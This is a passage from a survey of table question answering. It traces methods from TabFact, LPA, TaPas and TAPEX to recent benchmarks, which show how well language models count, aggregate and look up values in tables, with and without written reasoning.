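| TQA-Bench | 71.0% → 75.9% | 71.0% → 76.6% | 86.5% → 87.8% |
| BirdQA-R | 18.1% → 34.5% | 17.4% → 30.9% | 25.3% → 41.8% |
| DataBench, long tables | 31.5% → 42.4% | 28.0% → 36.7% | 28.9% → 47.3% |

Results on TQA-Bench and BirdQA-R had influenced the design of the rules, so Bolourani and colleagues fixed the method before testing Qwen2.5-7B on 299 new questions about tables with at least 10,000 rows. The model answered 35.8% correctly with TableRouter, 16.4% with the best alternative and 9.0% with the shortened table.

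Some of those failures come from the rules. In a further test with Qwen2.5-7B on 1,660 questions of mixed types, TableRouter got 47.1% of the counts right, compared with 25.4% when every question took the coverage route. But the coverage route alone did better on averages by 20 percentage points, on differences by 25, and overall, with 49.0% correct compared with 44.2%. Bolourani and colleagues point out that a statistic computed correctly from the wrong rows or the wrong column cannot answer the question.

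### The same rows with and without a computed result

These comparisons change both which rows the model receives and whether it receives a computed result. A controlled experiment in the same study changes only whether the model receives a computed result. Bolourani and colleagues selected 45 questions from BirdQA-R, 41 counts and four sums, for which all the qualifying rows fit in 2,000 tokens. They used the reference queries to identify these rows, so the experiment did not depend on TableRouter's rules. Each model answered once from the rows alone and once from the same rows plus their count, sum, average, minimum and maximum.

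| Model | Rows only | Rows and statistics | Gain | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 80.0% | 40.0 points | 26.7 to 55.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8% | 71.1% | 33.3 points | 17.8 to 48.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.7% | 93.3% | 6.7 points | 0.0 to 15.6 |

Both prompts contain the same rows, already selected from the long table, so neither a missing row nor a failed search can explain the difference. On the match table, this would be like giving the model the rows for Leeds and Stoke and asking how many home wins there were. Without the statistics in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B still got 27 of the 45 questions wrong. With them, it got 18 more right, so most of its errors arose after it had received the relevant rows.

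The experiment distinguishes errors in combining rows from errors caused by missing rows more clearly than it distinguishes them from errors in finding rows. A model can skip or misread one of the supplied rows while it counts, as Qwen3-8B did with the cycling results. The added statistics may contain the answer, which the model can then copy without reading or combining the rows. The gain therefore measures how much a ready-made result helps, not whether the model made better use of the rows. Qwen2.5-7B got nine questions wrong even with the statistics in its prompt, so a computed result doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

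Computed statistics still helped when they took up space that could have held more rows. In a separate test, Bolourani and colleagues put the statistics and the selected rows into the same 2,000 tokens that the coverage route normally fills with rows and column summaries. Accuracy on BirdQA-R and DataBench rose by 6 to 14 points across the three models.

The results for Qwen3.5-9B suggest that models are getting better at combining a few rows. This 2026 model is only slightly larger than Qwen2.5-7B, from 2024. With its thinking mode off, it answered 39 of the 45 questions correctly from the rows alone. It answered three more correctly when given the statistics, too few to rule out chance. The experiment included no larger models, and its 2,000-token limit excluded questions with thousands of qualifying rows.

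## TabFact and the first models trained on tables

Before ChatGPT, researchers were already choosing between having a neural network compute a result and having a program do it. In 2019, Chen and colleagues published TabFact, a set of statements about Wikipedia tables, along with two systems for checking whether the statements were true. One was a neural network that read the table as text. The other searched for a program and ran it on the table. They scored almost the same but failed for different reasons.

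### True and false statements

TabFact contains 118,275 statements about 16,573 tables. Each statement is labeled "entailed" if the table supports it or "refuted" if the table contradicts it. The tables are small, with 14 rows and five or six columns on average.

Paid crowd workers wrote the statements through two channels. In the simple channel, each statement concerned a single row and stayed close to the wording of the cells, as in "The match against Hull was away." Workers in the complex channel, who wrote 68,031 of the statements, were paid more to use freer wording and draw on several rows, with counts, averages, differences or superlatives. Checking many of these statements requires both linguistic and symbolic reasoning, and a single wrong part makes the whole statement false. For example, a model has to check two counts to verify "The club won three matches, two of them at home."

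Workers who invent false statements freely may favour certain words or write shorter sentences, and a model can learn to spot false statements from these habits without reading the table. Chen and colleagues therefore had workers turn true statements into false ones. For example, a worker might change "Derby was the home match with the largest crowd" to "Cardiff was the home match with the largest crowd." The workers had to keep the style and length, and could not simply insert "not" or "never". True and false statements had the same average length, 13.8 words.

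As a check, the researchers trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to classify the statements without seeing the tables. It got 50.5% right, compared with 50.4% for always guessing the more common label.

### Reading the table or searching for a program

The neural system, Table-BERT, gives BERT the statement and the linearized table together. BERT computes the probability that the statement is true, and the statement counts as entailed if that probability is above 0.5.

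The model's score depended on how the table was written out. With only separator marks between the cells, it scored 50.4%, no better than guessing. With short phrases, such as "row one's venue is home; the result is win", it scored 65.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to BERT's earlier training, which used only ordinary prose. Writing out the table column by column instead of row by row lowered the score to 57% or less.

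BERT accepts only a limited amount of text, so Table-BERT keeps just the columns in which a cell matches a phrase in the statement. This can remove the most important column. For example, the statement "Derby was the home match with the largest crowd" mentions an opponent and a venue but no attendance figure, so the rule would drop the attendance column.

The program-based system, the Latent Program Algorithm (LPA), works in three stages: linking, search and ranking. An example of a statement it could check is "The club won 2 home matches."

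Linking reduces words to their base forms, so "won" becomes "win", and looks for the longest matches between the statement and the cells. Here it finds "win" in the result column and "home" in the venue column, and it stores the number 2.

The search then combines about 50 operations. Each one accepts and returns particular types of value, such as a number, a piece of text, a set of rows, or true or false. For example, *count* takes a set of rows and returns a number, so the search never tries to count a single attendance figure. Some operations also need a trigger word in the statement. "More", for instance, permits a greater-than comparison. One path through the search reaches the right program in four steps:

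| Step | Operation | Result | Linked items not yet used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep rows where venue is "home" | Leeds, Derby, Stoke, Cardiff | win, 2 |
| 2 | keep rows where result is "win" | Leeds, Stoke | 2 |
| 3 | count the rows | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | compare the count with the stated 2 | true | none |

In the notation of the system, with *filter_eq* for keeping the rows that have a given value, this is:

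```
eq(count(filter_eq(filter_eq(all_rows; venue; home); result; win)); 2)
```

The search follows many other paths at the same time. One of them counts all six rows and compares 6 with 2. That comparison returns false, but the program is incomplete because it doesn't use "home" and "win", and a complete program must use every linked item. The search ends when it has collected more than 50 programs or the programs exceed seven steps. The search took about 2.5 seconds per statement on three 64-core machines.

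In the ranking stage, a small network scores how well each program fits the statement. The result of the top-ranked program becomes the verdict.

### Why the two systems tied

Chen and colleagues also had people judge 2,000 of the test statements, taking the majority vote of five workers on each.

| Test statements | Table-BERT | LPA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 65.1% | 65.0% | – |
| simple | 79.1% | 78.4% | – |
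| complex | 58.2% | 58.5% | – |
| the 2,000 that people judged | 68.1% | 68.6% | 92.1% |

LPA rarely executed the right program, so the tie on complex statements is weak evidence against executing programs for counts and superlatives. In a sample of 100 statements, LPA linked only 58% correctly, and the search found the true program for 51% of those. The true program was therefore available for just under 30% of the sample.

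A rough calculation shows how LPA could reach 65% with so little coverage. If LPA always chose the true program when it was available and guessed at random otherwise, it would be right in 30% of cases through the true program and in half of the remaining 70% by chance, for a total of 65%. In reality, the ranking stage often passed over the true program, so some of the wrong programs must have done better than chance.

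Many of LPA's correct verdicts therefore came from spurious programs. For the statement about Derby's crowd, the linked items are "Derby" and "home", and this short program uses both (*hop* reads a cell from a row):

```
eq(hop(filter_eq(all_rows; opponent; Derby); venue); home)
```

The program checks only whether the Derby match was at home and doesn't use the attendances. It returns true, which is correct for this statement. If "Cardiff" replaced "Derby", it would still return true, but that would be wrong.

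Yes-or-no labels make this problem especially severe. When the right answer is a number such as 87,800, few wrong programs will return it by accident, but a wrong program may well return "true" when that is the right answer. Nobody had written out the correct programs for training, so LPA's ranking network learned from the labels alone. It treated every program whose result agreed with the label as a good example, including the spurious ones. Chen and colleagues also tried a network that generated programs and was rewarded for correct verdicts. It reached only 54.1% by itself and 63.5% when it started from LPA's programs.

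Execution seemed to help when a statement suited LPA's operations. On 200 statements that each involved a single kind of reasoning, LPA did better than Table-BERT on counts and superlatives but worse on statements about a single row and on linguistic inference, where it was barely better than guessing. In one statement, a tennis player had won two games, but the table contained only the score "7-5, 6-4". LPA could not link the words to that cell, and none of its operations could interpret the score. The groups within the sample are small, but the pattern fits how the two systems work.

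Later systems tried to use LPA's programs without depending on just one program. *LogicalFactChecker* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2020) used a program as a plan for a neural network instead of executing it. Each operation had its own trained module, and the modules passed vectors to each other in the program's order. This raised accuracy to 71.7%, but the module for *count* only transforms vectors and does not actually count. In one example, the system had to check whether three golfers came from the United States, and it generated the correct program but gave the wrong verdict. Executing that program, which selects the rows, counts them and compares the result with 3, would have avoided the mistake.

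Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic-level Evidence Retrieval and Graph-based Verification Network for Table-based Fact Verification*, kept all the programs that returned true, apart from some with negations, and gave them to a network as additional facts about the table. A program that is spurious as a test of the statement can still be a correct fact. For example, the Derby match was at home, whether or not that settles the question about the crowd. This system reached 75.5% with a BERT model of the same size. TableRouter took a similar approach five years later.

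### TaPas: select the cells, then apply an operator

Many tables on the web are too untidy for a program to process without some cleaning, which was one reason to rely more on a neural network. Herzig, Nowak and colleagues (2020), in *TAPAS*, introduced a model that divides the task differently from both Table-BERT and LPA. The model, usually written TaPas, extends BERT and makes two predictions. It gives each cell a probability of being relevant, and it chooses between COUNT, SUM, AVERAGE and no operator. Ordinary software, rather than the network, then applies the chosen operator to the cells whose probability exceeds 0.5.

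TaPas also receives information that a plain linearized table leaves implicit. Each token comes with its row number, its column number and, for numbers and dates, the rank of the value within its column. Software computes the ranks in advance, so the model can perform an argmax by looking for the cell with the highest rank. In shortened training runs, removing the row and column numbers reduced accuracy on WikiTableQuestions from 29.0% to 17.3%, but removing the ranks did not reduce it.

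The difficulty lay in training. The training data gave only the final answer, such as 2, without the cells or the operator. A search for programs that return 2 would turn up COUNT over any two cells, most of them irrelevant. Herzig and colleagues avoided the search by making the operators differentiable, which means that their results change smoothly when the probabilities change. If cell *c* has the value *v* and the selection probability *p*, then

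COUNT = Σ *p*, SUM = Σ *p* · *v*, and AVERAGE = SUM / COUNT,

where the sums run over the cells of the chosen column. Suppose that TaPas, asked for the number of home wins, gives these probabilities to the cells in the attendance column:

| Match | Selection probability | Attendance | Probability × attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 0.9 | 21,400 | 19,260 |
| Hull | 0.1 | 18,900 | 1,890 |
| Derby | 0.2 | 24,100 | 4,820 |
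| Stoke | 0.8 | 19,700 | 15,760 |
| Luton | 0.3 | 10,200 | 3,060 |
| Cardiff | 0.1 | 22,600 | 2,260 |
| Total | 2.4 | | 47,050 |

The soft count is 2.4, the soft sum 47,050 and the soft average about 19,604. Training compares the correct answer with a mixture of the three, weighted by the probability of each operator. If COUNT has a probability of 98% and the others 1% each, the mixture is

0.98 × 2.4 + 0.01 × 47,050 + 0.01 × 19,604 ≈ 669.

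This is far from 2, so training pushes the model towards COUNT. Errors of this size can also make training unstable, so Herzig and colleagues skipped any example whose error exceeded a limit. Once the model consistently favours COUNT, training on the remaining error of 0.4 lowers the probabilities. When TaPas answers a question, it applies the cut-off at 0.5, which selects Leeds and Stoke and gives exactly 2.

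Lowering any of the six probabilities by 0.1 lowers the soft count by 0.1, so the count doesn't show which cells are wrong. Six probabilities of one third would also add up to 2, but none would pass the cut-off. Herzig and colleagues adjusted the training to push probabilities closer to 0 or 1. Even so, TaPas selected no cells in 13% of the errors they examined.

TaPas scored 42.6% on WikiTableQuestions, below the previous best of 44.5%. Extra training on either of two other sets of table questions raised its score to 48.7% or 48.8%. Spurious programs were much less common than in LPA. In a sample of 200 predictions, 96% of the correct answers that used an operator were also based on the right cells.

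In the shortened runs, training without the operators lowered accuracy on WikiTableQuestions from 29.0% to 23.1%. On WikiSQL, a set of simpler questions that crowd workers paraphrased from templates, accuracy on counting questions was 66.5% with operators and 28.2% without. This is weak evidence about long counts, because more than 98% of the aggregations in WikiSQL cover one cell or none. A model without operators could sometimes succeed by picking a 0 or a 1 from the table.

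TaPas can also answer fewer questions because it applies only one operator to each. It cannot count the actors whose average rating is above 4, since that requires averaging each actor's ratings and then counting the actors. It also cannot subtract one number from another.

### Training on millions of generated statements

TaPas had learned about tables by filling in missing words and cells, which rarely requires counting or comparison. In *Understanding tables with intermediate pre-training*, Eisenschlos, Krichene and Müller (2020) added an intermediate pretraining stage before the training on TabFact. During this stage, the model judged whether millions of automatically generated statements were true. They also changed the output to a single probability that the statement was true. With this output, no software applied an operator to selected cells, so any counting had to happen inside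 the network.

They produced the statements in two ways. For counterfactual statements, they took a sentence from Wikipedia and replaced a name or number with another from the same column of a related table, so "Greg Norman is Australian" became "Billy Mayfair is Australian." They generated synthetic statements from a small grammar of filters, aggregations and comparisons. For the match table, the grammar could produce "The sum of attendance when venue is home is 87,800", along with a false counterpart.

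The counterfactual labels were often unreliable. As a safeguard, some replacements were used only when the sentence also mentioned a second value from the same row, and the replacement came from a row where that second value was different. In a sample of 100 statements, the table refuted 82% of the supposedly false ones with this safeguard, but only 22% of those without it. Most of the 4.1 million pairs lacked this safeguard, yet training on them still improved the model.

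| Intermediate training | TabFact, all | TabFact, complex |
|---|---|---|
| none | 69.9% | 63.9% |
| counterfactual statements | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| synthetic statements | 77.9% | 72.0% |
| both | 78.5% | 72.5% |
| both, larger model | 81.0% | 75.6% |

The synthetic statements helped more, which suggests that practice with filters and aggregations was useful in itself. On the validation set, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 79.6% on superlatives but only from 62.3% to 71.1% on aggregations, which had the lowest score of any group after training. The model learned to check that a footballer had played in Seoul three times, but still failed to check whether a team had played more away games than home games, which takes two counts and a comparison.

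Models can also answer some yes-or-no questions correctly by guessing. To estimate how much they guessed, Eisenschlos and colleagues trained each version nine times and measured the share of statements that all nine runs judged correctly. Without the intermediate stage, this share was 24.2%, although a typical run got about 70% right. With an intermediate stage that used both kinds of statement, it rose to 55.5%. The models were more consistent, but their verdicts on many statements still varied between runs.

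### TAPEX: imitate the executor

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *TAPEX*, went further and trained a network to imitate a SQL executor. The network received a query and a linearized table, and had to output the query's result. To create up to five million training examples, they filled in SQL templates with headers and cell values from about 1,500 Wikipedia tables and ran the queries in a real database engine. For the match table, an example might pair a query that counts home wins with the output "2".

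TAPEX is built on BART, a general text model that generates its output token by token. After the SQL stage, Liu and colleagues trained it further on ordinary questions. TAPEX answers without writing a query or running a database, so it is a form of direct answering, even though an executor produced much of its training data.

On WikiTableQuestions, the SQL stage raised BART's score from 38.0% to 57.5%. That was a large advance in 2021, although small general-purpose models have since overtaken it. Two kinds of breakdown by operation show what the network had learned. The researchers sorted 500 of the questions by the operations they required, and they also tested the network, after the SQL stage, on nearly 20,000 new SQL queries about unfamiliar tables:

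| Operation | BART, questions | TAPEX, questions | TAPEX, SQL queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 40.1% | 65.7% | 90.6% |
| Aggregate | 26.9% | 57.4% | 89.9% |
| Superlative | 46.3% | 64.3% | 89.3% |
| Arithmetic | 33.1% | 53.5% | 87.3% |
| Comparative | 30.0% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Group | 49.5% | 66.7% | 84.2% |

Aggregation gained the most on ordinary questions, but the SQL results are better evidence of why models miscount. A SQL query specifies exactly which rows to select and what to compute, so the network had no question to interpret, yet it still got 10.4% of the queries wrong. The database engine that supplied the reference answers gets all of them right by definition. The test also favoured the network, because the queries came from the same kind of templates as the training data.

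Although TAPEX had practised executing SQL queries, it showed no significant advantage over BART when Liu and colleagues trained it to translate questions into SQL. They suggest that a model can learn to translate "total" as SUM without being able to add. Choosing the right operation and carrying it out thus appear to be separate skills, as is assumed when a model writes a program and an executor runs it.

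The SQL stage made less difference on TabFact, where BART alone scored 80.8% and TAPEX scored 84.2%. Much of the progress since Table-BERT therefore came from a larger and better general model. Training on synthetic reasoning examples brought *ReasTAP* (2022), another model based on BART, to 84.7%.

| System | Year | All | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table-BERT | 2019 | 65.1% | 79.1% | 58.2% |
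| LogicalFactChecker | 2020 | 71.7% | 85.4% | 65.1% |
| TaPas with generated statements, larger model | 2020 | 81.0% | 92.3% | 75.6% |
| BART | 2021 | 80.8% | 90.7% | 76.0% |
| TAPEX | 2021 | 84.2% | 93.9% | 79.6% |
| ReasTAP | 2022 | 84.7% | 94.1% | 80.1% |

By 2022, these systems handled statements about single rows well but still misjudged about a fifth of the complex ones.

### Which operations belong outside the network

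TaPas leaves aggregation to software, while TAPEX performs it inside the network. *Training Table Question Answering via SQL Query Decomposition* (Mouravieff, Piwowarski and Lamprier, 2024) compares the two approaches and introduces intermediate models, which start from TAPEX and output a partly finished calculation for ordinary software to complete. For the average home attendance, the best version would output the four relevant attendances and the averaging operator, and the software would compute 21,950.

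The test used 500 questions from WikiTableQuestions, 206 of which involved aggregation. A second run used the same questions but shuffled the cells within each column, which changes the facts in the table and often the correct answer. OmniTab, one of the models compared, builds on the TAPEX approach. *OmniTab* (2022) argues that SQL differs too much from ordinary questions to be the only training material, so the model's training data includes questions generated from SQL queries.

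| Model | Aggregation happens | All questions | Aggregation questions | All questions, cells shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaPas | in software | 52.6% | 43.7% | 42.6% |
| TAPEX | in the network | 55.2% | 38.8% | 43.4% |
| OmniTab | in the network | 58.8% | 47.1% | 45.4% |
| Best mixed model | in software | 58.6% | 52.4% | 53.6% |

TaPas was the weakest model overall but did better than TAPEX on aggregation. TAPEX's aggregation score is much lower than the 57.4% that Liu and colleagues reported, but the two groups used different samples and sorted the questions differently.

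Comparing two of the mixed models isolates the effect of aggregation more closely. When the network had to output the aggregated value itself instead of leaving that to software, accuracy on aggregation questions fell from 51.5% to 47.1%. With shuffled cells, it fell from 48.1% to 41.8%. These differences amount to about nine and thirteen questions, so they are suggestive rather than conclusive. Selecting rows and comparing values, however, worked better inside the network. Mouravieff and colleagues conclude that a network should handle selection and cleaning, and dedicated tools should handle aggregation and arithmetic.

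Selection stays inside the network because real tables are messy. An earlier system that translated questions into SQL scored 54.3% on tables that people had cleaned by hand, but only 27.2% on the original tables. A cell such as "21,400 (sold out)" can make a SQL query fail, but it causes no trouble for a network that can write out 21,400.

After shuffling, TaPas, TAPEX and OmniTab lost 10 to 13 percentage points, while the best mixed model lost 5. Mouravieff and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the models had partly learned which answers were likely instead of deriving them from the cells. Shuffling also removes useful patterns, such as sorting by rank, so some of the loss may have come from the tables becoming harder.

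None of these models could handle large tables. TaPas accepted 512 tokens of input, and 10% of the errors that Herzig and colleagues examined involved tables too big to fit. Liu and colleagues faced the same limit and noted that removing rows or columns to save space would lower accuracy. Later researchers continued to use the SQL stage. *Structural Deep Encoding for Table Question Answering* (2025) describes it as a common technique and again trains a BART model on inputs of 512 tokens.

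## How current models score on tables without tools

TAPEX and similar models needed training on tables and could read only short ones. Current general-purpose models can read a whole spreadsheet as text and answer questions about it without special training. They make far fewer mistakes than the earlier systems, but without running code, they are still much worse at counting and combining rows than at looking up a value. Claude Opus 4.7 is the newest frontier model scored in these tests, and models released since then may do better.

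### Overall scores

*FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations in March 2026 on spreadsheets in which private equity funds list the companies they have bought. Real spreadsheets of this kind are confidential, so the researchers filled the layouts of eight real ones with invented companies and figures. They also made two variants of each file, dropping about a third of the rows and altering the layout. The 24 files list between 22 and 152 companies each.

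Each model received a whole file as comma-separated text, a single question and a request for a direct, concise answer. Sixteen question templates produced about 500 questions per model.

| Model | Released | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | December 2025 | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking on | February 2026 | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 80.2% |
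| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking off | February 2026 | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | December 2025 | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 50.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | January 2024 | 24.8% |

With 500 questions, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the order of the top five means little. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored so low partly because six files exceeded its input limit, and the questions about them counted as errors.

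Ravnik and colleagues scored answers leniently, accepting numbers within 5% of the reference answer. A model that put the total home attendance in the match table at 84,000 instead of 87,800 would be marked correct. Fixed rules settled about half of the answers, and two language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash, judged another 48%. The two judges agreed on 93.1% of these, and the researchers reviewed the disagreements by hand, but this procedure would miss any mistake that both judges made. Five of the six authors work for Qubera AG, a company in Zurich, so the results would be more convincing if an outside group reproduced them.

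Scores on the older test sets are also well short of perfect for questions, but closer for true-or-false statements. In *Beyond Linearization*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on all 4,344 test questions in WikiTableQuestions, and it scored 78.6%, compared with 57.5% for TAPEX in 2021. On 2,024 statements from TabFact, Claude scored 91.2%, close to the 92.1% that people scored in Chen and colleagues' test. Wang and colleagues do not report whether the model's thinking mode was on.

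WikiTableQuestions and TabFact no longer separate strong models from weaker ones very well. When asked to reason in writing, GPT-5 mini scored 76.4% on WikiTableQuestions and 94.5% on TabFact, while Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, scored 72.7% and 91.0%.

*MMTU* covers a wider range of work, with 28,136 questions across 25 tasks, including answering questions about tables, checking statements, filling in missing cells and matching columns between tables. In results from about August 2025, GPT-5 scored highest at 69.6%, followed by OpenAI's o3 at 69.1% and GPT-5 mini at 66.7%. About a quarter of the questions ask for SQL, Python or spreadsheet formulas, so the overall score does not measure only how well a model reads and calculates without tools.

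In the benchmark paper's manual review of ten questions from each task, 38% of the errors were attributed to misunderstanding the table. In one case, a model correctly identified "Season(s)" as the column to transform but counted it as the fifth column instead of the sixth.

### The effect of the operation

An overall score averages results on operations that differ greatly in difficulty. Ravnik and colleagues sorted their questions into seven kinds. In the table, "entry" is when a fund bought a company, and an investment is unrealized while the fund still owns it. The three best models are Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 with reasoning and Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking.

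| Kind of question | Example | All ten | Three best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lookup | the entry value of a named company | 89.1% | 93.6% |
| List extraction | all companies in the newest fund | 85.5% | 93.3% |
| Filtering | funds with unrealized investments | 70.9% | 84.1% |
| Sorting | all companies by entry earnings | 37.5% | 79.2% |
| Aggregation | average entry value in each fund | 53.7% | 76.2% |
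| Counting | unrealized investments in each fund | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| Complex aggregation | median ratio of net debt to earnings | 19.6% | 33.3% |

Both counting templates ask for a number for every fund, so the counting score is not the accuracy of a single count. If a model counted each fund correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all eight funds in the largest file right only 66% of the time. The scoring partly makes up for this, because its looser rules could accept an answer with only three quarters of the funds right, and its 5% tolerance allows an error of one in a fund with more than 20 companies.

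A model can also miscount funds because it misjudges where each one begins and ends. Many of the files mark these boundaries only with a separator row, which looks like any other row once the text has lost its colours and bold type. Ravnik and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the difficulty. Even top models got only 83% on "How many funds are there?", which the benchmark classifies as simple lookup. By contrast, four of the five best models found the entry value of a named company every time.

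The 33.3% score for complex aggregation comes from one question template, which applied to 23 of the files. To answer, a model has to find each company's debt and earnings, divide one by the other and take the median of the results. The three best models together gave 23 correct answers out of 69, and the best single model got 11 out of 23. The low score is good evidence that models often fail at this calculation, but little evidence about other multi-step calculations.

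The sorting score is also hard to interpret. The fixed rules compared lists without regard to order, so a list with the right companies in the wrong sequence could count as correct.

Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *TeleTables*, found a smaller penalty for counting. In January 2026, they published 500 multiple-choice questions about tables in mobile network standards. Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model that did best on the test, scored as follows:

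| Skill | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Direct lookup | 94.7% |
| Arithmetic | 93.3% |
| Counting | 92.4% |
| Comparison | 86.6% |
| Aggregation | 81.7% |
| Several criteria at once | 62.5% |

Here counting was almost as accurate as lookup. Most of these tables are short (about 79% of the wider collection has at most 20 rows and 8 columns), and a model picked a count from a few options instead of producing one for every fund. The low score for questions with several criteria fits Dai and Fan's finding that conditions make counting harder. There were only 500 questions in all, so some groups must be small.

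*Net-Reason* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) compared four types of question about network documents. Data extraction means finding one cell, and aggregation means combining several. A third type involves comparing entries across several rows or columns. Logic questions require technical knowledge to interpret the table, such as knowing that a lower delay limit is stricter. The study tested open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on tables averaging about 14 rows and 5 columns.

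The reasoning models scored lower on aggregation and on comparisons across rows or columns than on data extraction and logic, although they wrote 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens for the aggregation and comparison tasks. So even in tables this small, combining cells was harder for the models than applying specialist knowledge to them.

In one WikiTableQuestions item, Claude Opus 4.7 had to count how many of a band's singles were released only as singles. It answered 22, but the correct answer is 18. Wang and colleagues attribute the error to filtering, because the model included songs that the table assigns to an album. In an example from *TABQAWORLD* (Kwok, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 had to sort a short table of names and numbers and write it out. It put the names in the right order but gave everyone the number 1, although four of the people had a 2 or a 3. A model can therefore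 perform the requested operation and still corrupt the data, which would make any later sum wrong.

### The effect of table size

Models score lower on large tables. In *FinSheet-Bench*, average accuracy across all models was 48.6% on the largest file and 86.2% on the easiest, but size explains only part of this gap. The easiest file also prints each fund's averages below its companies, so a model can copy some answers it would otherwise have to calculate. Models scored 31 points lower on another variant of the same spreadsheet, which has about as many companies but no printed averages.

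| File | Companies | Funds | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4A (largest) | 152 | 8 | 48.6% |
| 2B | about 59 | 5 | 55.2% |
| 7A | 34 | 3 | 56.8% |
| 3A | 114 | 6 | 70.7% |
| 2C (easiest) | about 59 | 5 | 86.2% |

The models did better on file 3A than on file 7A, even though 3A has more than three times as many companies. For the three best models, file length accounted for only 30% of the variation in accuracy between files. Of these three, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 82% of the 22 questions about the largest file, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each answered 55% correctly, even with reasoning on.

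Tests that group many tables by length show its effect on accuracy more reliably. Wang and colleagues ran such a test on RoT, a method that prompts a model to go through the table row by row in writing. With Llama 3.3 70B, RoT scored 80.6% on WikiTableQuestions tables of under 1,000 tokens, 71.4% on those of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens and 54.3% on longer ones. Only 81 questions concern the longest tables, but RoT scored a similar 54.1% on 1,110 questions from another test set whose tables average 734 rows.

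*MMTU* comes closer to isolating the effect of table size, because it sorts the questions within each task into four groups by table length. As tables got longer, accuracy fell from each group to the next for all four models examined, including GPT-5. But even within one task, longer tables may come with harder questions. Measuring the effect of size alone would require adding irrelevant rows to a table and asking the same question again.

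### The effect of written reasoning

The most direct way to measure what written reasoning adds is to test the same model with and without it.

| Test | Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FinSheet-Bench* | GPT-5.2 | 57.7% | 80.4% | 22.8 points |
| *FinSheet-Bench* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.7% | 80.2% | 13.6 points |
| *MMTU* | Qwen3-32B | 37.9% | 50.6% | 12.7 points |
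| *MMTU* | Qwen3-8B | 35.3% | 47.3% | 12.0 points |
| WikiTableQuestions | Llama 3.3 70B | 51.1% | 72.7% | 21.6 points |
| TabFact | Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 91.0% | 10.0 points |

For Llama, only the prompt changed. The other models used their developers' own reasoning settings, which Ravnik and colleagues note may change several things at once, so the gain may not come entirely from the written steps. GPT-5.2 also wrote far more with reasoning on, averaging 1,118 tokens per question compared with 106 with it off.

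Comparisons between different models also suggest that reasoning helps, but less clearly. On *TeleTables*, Qwen3-32B answered 91.2% of questions correctly on average, while the older Qwen2.5-32B, which doesn't reason by default, answered 82.5%. The gap was 17 points on the harder half of the questions, which need several steps, compared with 9 points overall. Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, also beat the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 by about 10 points. Because the Qwen3 models are newer too, reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

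On *Net-Reason*, reasoning models scored 13 to 42 points higher than the corresponding base models, which were not trained to follow instructions, and wrote 2 to 15 times as many tokens. Belkhiter and colleagues also tried several ways of shortening the reasoning, such as stopping a model once it seemed confident. These saved 20 to 40% of the tokens on aggregation and on comparisons across rows or columns, but up to 40 to 60% on data extraction and logic. This suggests that models need a larger share of their reasoning for aggregation questions, which would make sense if they have to go through the cells one by one.

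Reasoning narrows the gap in scores between operations but doesn't close it. The three best models on *FinSheet-Bench* all reason before they answer, yet together they scored 27 points lower on counting than on simple lookups.

### Why one score can mislead

Some answers marked wrong are correct, because the reference answer is mistaken or the question is unclear. Before publication, *MMTU* used o4-mini to check its questions and removed about 8% because they were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. This may also have removed sound questions that o4-mini could not solve, which would raise every model's score.

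Test questions can still be doubtful after people check them. Belkhiter and colleagues discarded 91 of their first 510 questions, then asked three experts to audit 48 questions from the final set. Two experts accepted every reference answer, but the third rejected six. On average, the experts considered 91.7% of the questions fully answerable from the table. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) reports that accuracy rose significantly when the researchers left out test items that annotators had judged bad.

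Such problems matter most when scores are high. If 4% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model would score about 96%, and a model at 92% would be much closer to perfect than it seems. On WikiTableQuestions, scoring by exact string match adds to the uncertainty. With Wang and colleagues' method, which presents the table as a graph, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.9% and the much smaller GPT-5 mini scored 85.4%. GPT-5 mini is unlikely to be better at reading tables, so how the models format their answers may explain part of the difference.

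A model's high score can come partly from memory if the test tables were in its training data. WikiTableQuestions dates from 2015, so most language models were probably trained on its tables, which is why Kwok and colleagues added two test sets from 2025 to a preliminary experiment. Ezzakri and colleagues measured how much such exposure can help. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on network standards, including tables from the benchmark but none of its questions, and then asked the questions without showing the tables. The training raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 50%. Invented figures like those in *FinSheet-Bench* avoid this problem, at least until the files enter training data.

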